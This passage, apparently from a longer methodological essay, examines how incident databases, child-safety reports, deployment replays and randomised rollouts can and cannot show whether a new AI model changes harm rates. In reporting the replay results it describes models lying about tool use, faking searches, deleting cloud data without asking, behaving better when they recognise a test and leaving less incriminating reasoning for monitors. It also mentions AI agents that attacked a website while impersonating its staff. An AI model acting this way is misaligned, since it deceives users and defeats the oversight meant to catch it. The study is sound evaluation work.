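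Shares of incidents by type can also mislead, because a type's share can fall while its number of incidents rises. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes and finds that some themes' share of coverage is growing, some themes' share is shrinking, and the rest fluctuate. In the AI Incident Database, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of incidents, according to MIT, whose researchers use a language model to classify the entries. The share they attribute to a system's lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. More reliable systems could explain that fall, but so could a rise in deepfakes, which would reduce every other category's share even if no system had improved. MIT describes such trends as indicative only, partly because reporting is voluntary.

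### News counts and California's collision records

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare news-based counts with something better. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the collisions reported to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. (They give the length of this period as 85 months, although those dates span 74.)

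The database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, and the DMV recorded between 0 and 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, which means that one accounts for about 1.5 per cent of the variation in the other. Delays in the news do not explain the mismatch. When Abraham and colleagues shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, the strongest correlation was 0.199, at two months, and none was statistically significant.

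They then applied the same rules to each series to sort every month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The two series agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over chance that was achieved:

(15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 would mean complete agreement, so 0.062 is close to none. The news-based series had no incidents in 54 per cent of months. According to the paper, companies reported at least one collision every month, which seems inconsistent with its stated range of 0 to 22. Even so, the company reports leave little doubt that the news missed most collisions.

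An algorithm that looks for changepoints, dates at which the typical level of a series shifts, also gave different results for the two sources.

| Changepoint | DMV collisions | News-based incidents |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Yes | No |
| February 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| December 2021 | Yes | No |
| October 2022 | No | Yes |
| August 2023 | Yes | No |
| November 2024 | Yes | Yes |

Abraham and colleagues think the three shifts missing from the news probably reflect changes in testing during the pandemic and the suspension of operations by Cruise, then one of the largest operators. The October 2022 shift appears in the news but has no counterpart in the collision data, so someone studying releases with only the news might have looked for a software update to explain it.

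The comparison probably somewhat understates how well news coverage tracks collisions. Counts as low as 0 to 4 a month are noisy even when the selection is unbiased. If collisions averaged eight a month with a standard deviation of five, and journalists covered a random tenth of them, the expected correlation would be only about 0.5. The database also includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, which the state's testing records do not cover. Journalists also reasonably pay more attention to a pedestrian's death than to a scraped bumper, so their stories may track severe crashes better than they track all collisions. Even so, the observed correlation of 0.123 is far below 0.5, although self-driving is one of the most closely watched uses of AI.

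From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of news-based incidents was essentially flat, with a slope of −0.007 a month, while incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. The p-value for that decline was 0.274, meaning that a trend at least this strong would appear more than a quarter of the time if the true rate were constant. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growing deployment, not growing risk, explains the number of incidents. That is plausible, but the evidence for a falling rate is weak. The rate is also based on news reports, so it would fall if journalists lost interest in minor robotaxi mishaps.

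Reading the entries proved more useful than counting them. Abraham and colleagues could use the text to identify Waymo's arrival on California's roads, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in October 2023. These events changed exposure, and an analyst who knows about them can avoid attributing their effects to the cars' software. But the researchers already knew the industry well, so this shows what experts can do with such a database and is not a blind test.

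### When novelty makes a harm newsworthy

A database that missed 90% of incidents at random would still give the right ratio of incidents between two models, though less precisely. The ratio becomes biased when an incident's chance of being published depends on the model involved, as it will if journalists find incidents more interesting when the model is new.

Suppose an old and a new chatbot have the same number of conversations and each causes 1,000 incidents, 100 of them serious. Journalists publish 60 per cent of the serious cases from both chatbots. They publish 20 per cent of the new chatbot's mild cases but only 2 per cent of the old one's, because those are no longer surprising.

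| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Serious share of all incidents | 10% | 10% |
| Published serious cases | 60 | 60 |
| Published mild cases | 18 | 180 |
| All published cases | 78 | 240 |
| Serious share of published cases | 77% | 25% |

The chatbots are identical, but an analyst who counts published cases will wrongly conclude that the new one causes three times as many incidents, or, by comparing the severity of those cases, that its failures are much milder.

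Publication is a collider because the newness of the model and the severity of the incident both affect it. Newness and severity are unrelated among all 2,000 incidents but related among the published ones, because a failure of the old chatbot usually had to be serious to get into the news. Restricting the analysis to published cases amounts to controlling for publication, and controlling for a collider can create an association between its causes. An analyst using a news-based database cannot avoid this, because the database contains only published cases.

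The direction of the error depends on which cases editors choose to publish. Newness might affect coverage only of serious cases. If each chatbot had 100 serious and 900 mild cases, and journalists published 60 per cent of the new chatbot's serious cases, 20 per cent of the old one's and 2 per cent of mild cases from either, the new chatbot would have 78 published incidents and the old one 38. Serious cases would make up 77 per cent of the new chatbot's total and 53 per cent of the old one's, so the new chatbot would appear to cause harm more often and to cause more severe harm. Measuring how strongly newness affects coverage would require a sample of unpublished cases.

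News coverage can also lead to more reports. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database said in a blog post that deepfake-enabled fraud was now "a default business model". Four days later, Abraham and colleagues report, the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Readers and journalists who see such a headline may look harder for more cases and submit them to the database. An automated monitor can count the coverage itself as a new event, as the OECD's monitor did with news of the study of scheming on X.

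### Late reports and missing versions

Many incidents enter the record long after they happen. For the self-driving cases, Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days between the event and its report. The delay curve they fitted implies that the median is only about 17 days, but that about a third of reports take more than eight weeks.

The direction in which these delays bias a comparison depends on which date the analyst uses. Suppose a release doesn't change the incident rate, and an analyst compares the eight weeks before it with the eight weeks after, counting as soon as the second period ends. If the analyst sorts incidents by the date they happened, the earlier ones have had much longer to come to light. With the delays that Abraham and colleagues estimated, about 73 per cent of the earlier incidents would be on record but only about 53 per cent of the later ones. The new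 model would appear to have 27 per cent fewer incidents, and the gap would shrink as late reports came in. If the analyst sorts by the date of the report instead, late reports about the old model count against the new one.

Chatbot harms may take especially long to surface because the conversations are private. A family or a prosecutor may find them months later, and the public may learn of them only from a court filing. One well-publicised lawsuit can prompt other families to come forward with older cases. The May to July 2026 round-up has 11 entries on chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal risks. At least eight concern events dated July 2025 or earlier, including a suicide in Montreal and a school stabbing in Finland. A chart by date of entry would show all eight as harms of mid-2026, although OpenAI had replaced ChatGPT's default model several times since the events.

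Even with the correct date, an analyst cannot always identify the model. Seven of the 11 titles mention ChatGPT without a version, and one names GPT-4o. An analyst can guess the version from the date, but this is unreliable when a company updates a model without announcing it or routes messages between several models. Sometimes the people affected do not know which model was involved. In October 2026, AI agents operated by a safety-testing firm tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Epoch's account, which became Incident 1828, names no model or developer because Epoch had not independently verified which ones were involved.

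For scams and deepfakes, the maker of the tool is also often unknown. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Atherton told him that when a scam circulates on Facebook or Instagram, Meta is implicated, but the tools used to make it go unreported. If people name the tool mainly when it is famous or newly launched, counting only cases with a known developer will overstate the role of famous and new models.

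### What happened with pills and pedals

Drug-safety researchers call a rise in reports caused by publicity or official warnings "stimulated reporting". They have also long suspected that new drugs attract extra reports simply for being new. In 1984, J. C. P. Weber described how reports of side effects from anti-inflammatory drugs rose until about the end of the second year on the market and then declined, even as prescriptions kept growing. This pattern became known as the Weber effect, but Hoffman and colleagues (2014) found that most of 62 drugs approved in the United States between 2006 and 2010 did not follow it. An analyst should therefore not subtract a standard launch effect from the number of reports about a new AI model.

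A change to a thyroid medicine in New Zealand comes closer to a model update, since patients kept taking what they regarded as the same product. In 2007 the manufacturer of Eltroxin moved production and changed the tablet's inactive ingredients and appearance, but not its active ingredient. Faasse, Cundy and Petrie (2009) write in *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* that the authorities had received 14 reports of side effects in the previous 30 years, then more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the change. The yearly rate rose about 2,000-fold. Reporting was highest in the areas with the most intense media coverage. Some patients may have needed a new dose, and many of the symptoms were real to the people who had them. But the 2,000-fold rise cannot measure how much worse the tablets had become, particularly since the 14 earlier reports must have missed nearly all the side effects that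 occurred before the change.

Toyota's acceleration crisis shows how publicity can prompt people to report old incidents. In August 2009 a runaway Lexus crashed near San Diego, killing four people, and Toyota went on to recall millions of cars. By mid-February 2010, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had received complaints alleging 34 deaths since 2000 from sudden acceleration in Toyota vehicles. Drivers and families had reported 13 of those deaths in the previous three weeks, for crashes as far back as 2005. By late May the total was 89, roughly four times what it had been four months earlier, but much of the increase came from reports of earlier crashes.

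Many critics blamed the electronic throttles that Toyota had introduced several years before. NASA engineers investigated for the regulator and reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that could explain the dangerous accelerations. Some pedals did stick, and some floor mats could trap them, but these were mechanical defects. The complaints were therefore a good reason to investigate, but poor evidence about which technology was at fault or how quickly the danger was growing.

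### From 947 reports to 75,027

Companies can find incidents by searching their own systems, without waiting for a journalist or a lawsuit. The number they find depends on what they scan, how sensitive their tools are and how many staff review the results.

OpenAI's reports of child exploitation to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse, grew 79-fold in a year. The figures for the first half of 2024 come from a letter OpenAI sent to the US Senate, and those for 2025 come from its child-safety disclosures.

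| | First half of 2024 | First half of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to NCMEC | 947 | 75,027 | 79-fold |
| Pieces of content reported | 3,252 | 74,559 | 23-fold |
| Pieces of content per report | 3.4 | 1.0 | −71% |

Part of the increase comes from OpenAI putting fewer pieces of content in each report. The average report covered more than three pieces in 2024 and about one in 2025. At the 2024 average, the 2025 content would have filled about 21,700 reports instead of 75,027. The number of pieces of content is a better measure than the number of reports, though it also includes duplicates.

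User growth accounts for another part of the rise. In August 2025 the head of ChatGPT said that the app had four times as many weekly users as a year earlier, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. Reported content rose 23-fold, so reported content per user rose nearly sixfold.

OpenAI's other two explanations, extra review capacity from late 2024 and new places to upload images, could contribute to this remainder, as could a real rise in abuse per user. OpenAI has not published the figures that would separate these causes, such as the number of images it scanned or the share of flagged cases its staff had time to review. Without those figures, the sixfold rise is compatible with more abuse per user, the same amount or less.

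None of these possibilities is much evidence about the model. OpenAI reports uploads of abuse material as well as requests for it. It finds known images by hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a library of fingerprints, and uses a classifier to look for new ones. A person who uploads an illegal photograph can trigger a report whichever model is running. A request can count even if the model refuses it, so a new model that refused every such request could leave the total unchanged.

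Changes in the number of pieces of content per report explain almost none of the 69 per cent rise in reports over the following year. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,226 pieces of content for the first half of 2026, still about one per report.

The law that first required platforms to report child sex trafficking had an effect of similar size. Platforms' reports of it rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC.

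### Amazon's ticked boxes

Companies ticked the "Generative AI" checkbox on NCMEC's reporting form in 67,000 reports in 2024 and in 485,000 in the first six months of 2025. The New York Times reported the 2025 figure under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet, and the press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that such material was spreading at an alarming rate.

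Amazon had sent 380,000 of the 485,000 "Generative AI" reports, and by its own account none of them concerned AI-generated material, so at least 78 per cent of the reports did not. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material) that Amazon was scanning data it had collected to train AI models for matches with known abuse images of real children. When it found a match, it sent a report and ticked the "Generative AI" box.

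Many of Amazon's reports may not have concerned abuse material. Amazon said it deliberately set a low threshold for matches, which produced a high percentage of false positives. Its AI division sent an average of 84 reports a day in 2024 and more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025. NCMEC could not check them because they contained neither the file nor its digital fingerprint. The head of NCMEC's tipline called the volume "an outlier" and said it raised questions about where the data came from, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026).

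Amazon removed the child sexual abuse material before training its models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). This precaution, meant to make its models safer, produced hundreds of thousands of reports that looked like evidence of harm from AI. A reader who compared companies by these totals would have ranked Amazon as by far the most dangerous.

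The checkbox was ambiguous before Amazon started using it this way. Under NCMEC's technical instructions, it marks a file believed to contain AI-generated content. In practice, companies also tick it when a user types a request for abuse material or uploads a known image as part of a prompt. These events have different implications for a model, and only some involve anything the model produced. Companies can explain what they mean in a free-text field, but automated reports may leave it empty.

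NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* separates some of these meanings for the full year. Of 1.5 million reports with a link to generative AI, more than 1.1 million came from Amazon's scans of training data. Among the rest, more than 182,000 involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. The 1.5 million total is about 22 times the 67,000 reports of 2024, while 182,000 is less than three times as many. Even the smaller ratio is only a rough estimate of growth, because the 2024 total combines all the meanings of the checkbox and may include earlier scans by Amazon.

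A fall in the count could be as misleading as the rise was. NCMEC says the quality of Amazon's reports improved significantly in the early months of 2026. If Amazon also raises its threshold for a match, hundreds of thousands of reports could disappear from the next annual total even if people use AI to abuse children just as often.

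## Can replay or random assignment isolate the effect of the model?

A company with its own conversation logs can use two methods to keep changes in users, requests and reporting from distorting a comparison between models. In a replay, it has a different model answer recorded conversations. In a randomised rollout, it gives the new model to a random group of users and compares them with the other users over the same weeks.

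### How a replay works

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a form of replay called Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
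4. Have another model grade each reply for every tracked kind of misbehaviour, using instructions that stay fixed from then on. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the result with the forecast.

Suppose someone exchanged several messages with GPT-5.2 about insomnia. The researchers might keep the conversation through the second question, delete the rest and have GPT-5.4 answer. The traffic mix is then identical for both models, because GPT-5.4 gets the same question from the same person at the same point in the conversation. In the bias formula, δ is zero for every characteristic of the users and their requests, including those nobody recorded. A viral prompt or a school holiday can affect which conversations enter the sample, but both models answer the same ones. News coverage doesn't affect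 the count either, because the grader reads every reply whether or not a user complained.

Replay isolates the effect of the model when an analyst compares two models' replies to the same conversations. OpenAI's main test was harder because replay had to forecast the rate of bad replies after a release, when people would be having different conversations.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It studied four models that reason before they answer, the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour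 it tracked, 11 were harmful content, such as unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. On 20 April, after the release, it replaced them with forecasts from an improved simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the final forecasts were still blind to the results. The researchers later found two errors in their comparison figures, and both corrections made the replay look less impressive.

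They compared the replay with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real requests chosen because earlier models had answered them badly. The other assumed that the new model would misbehave at the same rate as the old one.

In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92 per cent) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54 per cent). Part of this gap comes from three cases concerning extremism, where no model failed on any challenging prompt, so the prompts predicted no change and the researchers counted them as wrong. Without extremism, the replay was right in 9 of the 10 remaining cases and the challenging prompts in 7. The replay still did better, but ten cases are too few to measure its advantage well.

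OpenAI reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in bad replies per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
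| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay predicted almost exactly how much the rate of lying about tools would rise, which was a tripling. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted that this rate would fall by about 85 per cent, but it more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

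The replay had no clear advantage over assuming the rate would stay the same. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. Williams and colleagues point out that it did better where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, winning 8 of 11 comparisons, compared with 3 of 9 elsewhere. But a method that always predicts no change is bound to do badly on cases selected because the rate changed, and a company doesn't know before a release which cases those will be.

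### Changed conversations and a faulty simulator

A forecast can fail because people's conversations changed or because the simulation did not behave like ChatGPT. To separate the two, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own deployment. The error in the forecast is then the product of two ratios:

forecast ÷ real rate = (simulated rate on old conversations ÷ simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations ÷ real rate)

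In the first ratio, the model and the simulator stay the same and only the conversations differ. In the second, the model and the type of conversation stay the same, so any gap larger than chance comes from the simulator.

With a perfect simulator, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The much larger errors, including the 21-fold error, came mainly from the simulator. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, a problem they have since fixed.

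A factor of about 2.5 is a serious problem for anyone who compares raw rates before and after a release, even though it is small next to 21. With the model held fixed, a change in conversations between two neighbouring releases could multiply or divide the rate of one kind of misbehaviour by that much. The figure reflects changes in users and also the earlier replies in each recorded conversation, which came from whichever model was in service. The new conversations therefore differ partly because GPT-5.4 shaped them.

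### Changes within a single release

Williams and colleagues also compared week-to-week changes in real traffic under one model with the changes from that model to the next. The median change was larger within a deployment than between neighbouring deployments. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between deployments were larger, so the largest changes were more likely to come with a new model.

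According to the study, OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments while each model was in service, so the product did not stay the same within a deployment. Weekly rates also vary by chance. If the study's 200,000 GPT-5 conversations were spread evenly over its 14 weeks, each week had about 14,000. Misbehaviour that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies would appear less than once a week on average, so some weeks would have none and others two or three.

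These cautions make it harder to say why the rates moved, but they don't make before-and-after comparisons more reliable. For a typical kind of misbehaviour in these data, an ordinary-sized change at the release date is therefore weak evidence about the model. A very large change is better evidence if it is based on more than a few cases.

Omitted variables also affect how the replay is scored. Williams and colleagues compared its predictions with raw changes in ChatGPT's rates. If a new model lowered a rate but a new system prompt raised it by more, a replay that correctly measured the model's effect would be counted as wrong.

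### Replaying both models

OpenAI has since started to replay the old model as well as the new one. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), both GPT-5.5 and the new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, respond to conversations that users originally had with GPT-5.5. If the simulator inflates both models' rates by 20 per cent, the ratio between them stays correct. But errors that the models don't share don't cancel, so a simulated search tool that disrupts only one model would still distort the result.

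By this method, disallowed sexual content rose by 40 per cent, from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies, and bad replies about mental health fell by roughly 40 per cent, from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. These were the only statistically significant changes in disallowed content. The test was lenient, with a threshold of 0.1 and no correction for the number of categories, so up to one in ten unchanged categories would appear significant by chance. OpenAI also had to skip the method's last step, checking forecasts against what happened, for the previous release, GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulator too much for a fair comparison.

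Replay is harder for agents, which edit files and send requests to other systems. An unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another model imitate the systems' responses. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and 34 of GPT-6 Astra's, a fall of 53 per cent (95 per cent interval roughly 30 to 69 per cent).

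It is less clear how much of this fall was a change in behaviour. The two models ran with different system prompts, so the prompt changed along with the model. The monitor also judged the models largely by their written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. The monitor may therefore have been more likely to miss the same misbehaviour in Astra.

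Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Astra's reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks and Sol's in 2.8 per cent, against 0.76 per cent in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer severe flags. Test awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, although a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Ordinary chats are easier to replay convincingly. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of replayed chats and 5.4 per cent of real ones as tests, compared with almost all conventional test cases.

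### What a replay misses

Deployment Simulation generates only one reply. If a new model is warmer, people may confide more in it over the following weeks, become dependent on it or bring it problems they used to take elsewhere. A replay cannot capture these changes because the user's messages are already written. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. This result is reassuring about bad replies, which a grader can spot one at a time, but less so about harms that build up slowly. A replay also leaves out the people a launch attracts, so it cannot measure the total effect of a release.

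OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Such behaviour can still happen often. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users sent just one message a week, a failure at that rate would happen 6,000 times a week.

A replay also doesn't measure injury. The grader decides whether a reply broke a rule, but nobody knows whether the reply harmed, or would have harmed, its reader. A new model could halve the number of bad replies about self-harm but prevent far fewer than half of the injuries if the remaining bad replies go to the people most at risk.

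### A public version for outsiders

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT's models and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations, the estimated rates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat estimates were right about which of two models was better 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

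In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. WildChat conversations exposed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although they predate the model by more than a year. Across all categories, 95 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is precise enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to detect a 30 per cent improvement. The errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour linked to tools and long tasks, probably because two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages.

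Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for dishonest and similar behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but it made estimates of how often models concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

WildChat's age is also an advantage. Its requests never change, so a researcher can give the same ones to every new model from any company, and new users or viral prompts cannot account for the differences. This measures the model's effect for people who used a free chatbot in 2023 and 2024, which may differ from its effect for today's users. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of the prompts to 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, an auditing tool developed at Anthropic, and the two rankings of these models had a correlation of 0.97. An OpenAI model graded the responses, and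 the researchers acknowledge that it may have favoured other OpenAI models. They could check WildChat against real traffic only for OpenAI's models.

### Letting chance choose the users

A randomised rollout, an A/B test that assigns users to groups by chance, can capture much of what a replay misses, because real people use each model throughout the experiment. A lawsuit or a school holiday affects both groups alike. Any average differences between the users in each group, recorded or not, are due to chance and shrink as the groups grow, whereas the bias in a before-and-after comparison does not shrink with more users.

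Random assignment measures how the new model affects existing users, including through any change in how they use it. It misses part of the release's total effect, since it excludes harm among people who join because of the launch. Comparing incidents per conversation does not necessarily isolate the model's effect, because people may ask the new model about different things, so a replay measures that effect more cleanly.

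Random assignment does not protect against every error. If the new model comes with a new safety filter, the experiment measures their combined effect. If users know they have the new model, they may watch it more closely and complain more. An experiment can also miss problems that nobody measures, as OpenAI learned when a small live test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update looked good.

### How many users a rare harm needs

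Let p₀ be the share of users whom the old model harms in a month and p₁ the share whom the new model harms. For two equal groups, a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the required size is approximately:

users per group = 7.85 × (p₀ + p₁) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the significance level and the 80 per cent chance: (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 7.85. If the old model harms 1 user in 100,000 and the new one harms half as many, each group needs:

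7.85 × 0.000015 ÷ 0.000005² ≈ 4.7 million users

| Users harmed per month by the old model | To detect a fall of 50% | To detect a fall of 30% | To detect a fall of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 148,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million | 15 million | 149 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 47 million | 148 million | 1.5 billion |

The figures are per group, so an experiment needs twice as many people in total. The bottom-right cell would require about 3 billion users, far more than ChatGPT has.

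The number of incidents matters more than the number of users. In every row, detecting a halving takes about 47 incidents in the old model's group and 24 in the new model's group. If the company learns of only 5 per cent of incidents, it needs 20 times as many users, or 94 million per group for a harm that affects 1 in 100,000. Few companies could run an experiment that large, and none could run it on the serious injuries that matter most.

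Companies can instead study bad replies, which are easier to find because a grader can read every reply. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gave bad replies about self-harm 3.7 times per 100,000. By the same formula, detecting a halving of that rate would take about 1.3 million graded replies per group. The true number is somewhat higher, because a few users may account for many of the bad replies, and ten from one person provide less information than ten from different people. Like a replay, this approach measures bad replies rather than injuries.

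Randomisation need not expose more people to a risky model. Many companies already release new versions gradually, and they could choose the first users at random. To detect a halving of the 1-in-100,000 harm with a tenth of users on the new model, a company would need about 19 million users in total, twice as many as with equal groups, but only 1.9 million would have the new model, instead of 4.7 million. The company would have to hold the rollout at that stage for the full month. It would also lose the benefit of randomisation if it gave paying customers the model first, because they differ from other users.

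### When users influence one another

The simple comparison assumes that the model one person uses doesn't affect what happens to people in the other group. Harms that spread in public break this assumption. For example, people on X copied one another's prompts to have Grok generate images of people undressed.

Suppose some people use a photo-editing app to make humiliating pictures of strangers. The old model grants half of these requests and the new one only a quarter. But the new model's pictures are more lifelike, and people who see them online want to make their own. The company splits its users into two equal groups.

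| | Requests per group | Share granted | Pictures per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the old model | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Experiment, old model's group | 2,500 | 50% | 1,250 |
| Experiment, new model's group | 2,500 | 25% | 625 |
| Everyone has the new model | 4,000 | 25% | 1,000 |

In the experiment, the new model's group makes half as many pictures as the old model's group, which is the correct model effect. But releasing the model to everyone doubles the number of pictures, from 500 to 1,000 per group. The experiment doesn't detect this increase because the craze also reached the old model's users, so their picture count isn't what it would have been without the release. The people in the pictures may not use the app, so a survey of harm among its users could miss them too.

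A company can reduce this problem by assigning whole countries or workplaces instead of individuals, since people mostly influence others nearby, although online trends still cross borders. This makes the sample much smaller. An experiment with 40 countries has only 40 units, however many people live in them, and a scandal in one large country could dominate the result.

Users can also switch models after being randomly assigned to one. OpenAI says ChatGPT lets people retry prompts on a less capable model when GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards interfere. If an analyst counts incidents by the model that wrote the answer, some of the riskiest prompts will be counted under the less capable model instead. Counting by each user's originally assigned group avoids this, but it measures the effect of being offered the new model rather than of always using it.

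### Safer models with riskier conversations

Companies often run several models side by side without assigning them to users at random. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used AI judges to look for failures in real ChatGPT conversations. The judges found fewer untrue statements from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, but more problems with its tone. These findings are plausible because they match release notes and comments on social media. But each model's conversations came from its own users, and people who wanted a warm companion may have preferred GPT-4o, so the comparison alone can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of what people asked it.

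The bias can be much larger when a company sends its riskiest conversations to its safest model, as OpenAI began to do with ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025. Suppose a service has a million conversations, 50,000 of them sensitive. The new model is half as likely as the old one to cause harm in either kind of conversation. The company sends it 80 per cent of the sensitive conversations and 20 per cent of the ordinary ones.

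| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 760,000 | 190,000 |
| Harm rate in ordinary conversations | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Sensitive conversations | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Harm rate in sensitive conversations | 10% | 5% |
| Harmful conversations in total | 1,760 | 2,095 |
| Overall harm rate | 0.23% | 0.91% |

The new model is twice as safe as the old one on every kind of request, but it looks four times as harmful. An outsider who knew only which model had answered would conclude that the company should withdraw the new model, but withdrawing it would increase the number of harmful conversations.

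Comparing the models separately on sensitive and ordinary conversations gives the correct answer in this example. In practice, the analyst needs the routing system's risk score for each conversation, and two groups may be too coarse. If the system sends the riskiest sensitive conversations to the new model, some bias will remain within that group. The analyst can also compare conversations just above and just below the system's cutoff, which should be almost equally risky. This estimates the model's effect on borderline conversations, but not on the most dangerous ones.

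Random assignment would isolate the model's effect, but it would mean knowingly sending some people in distress to the weaker model. The company could avoid this with a replay, by having the old model answer the 40,000 sensitive conversations that went to the new one without showing the answers to anyone. If the rates in the table held, the old model would give about 4,000 harmful answers, compared with 2,000 from the new one.

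The replay would have to reproduce how the service treats each user. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more requests from people it has flagged as potentially high-risk. If a replay leaves out the flag, the model will refuse fewer of these people's requests than it does in the real service, and the replay will overstate the harm in the conversations where harm is most likely.

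## What can be learned from before-and-after counts alone?

Most people who argue about a release, such as journalists, regulators and university researchers, can't see the company's conversation logs or control who gets the new model. They usually have only a list of dated reports. Four study designs can remove some of the bias from comparisons based on such a list. Each replaces the assumption that nothing else changed with a weaker one, but AI releases often violate the weaker assumption too.

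### Projecting the old trend

An interrupted time series compares the reports after a release with the number that the earlier trend predicts, rather than with the earlier average. The usual equation is:

log(expected reports) = a + bt + τD + c(t − t₀)D

t is the week, t₀ is the week of the release, and D is again 0 before the release and 1 after it. b is the growth rate before the release, τ is the jump at the release, and c is any change in the growth rate afterwards.

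Suppose reports grow by 5 per cent a week both before and after a release. The average for the eight weeks after the release is then 48 per cent higher than for the eight weeks before, but an interrupted time series analysis shows no jump and no change in growth. The analyst doesn't need to know how many people use the chatbot, as long as that number grows smoothly.

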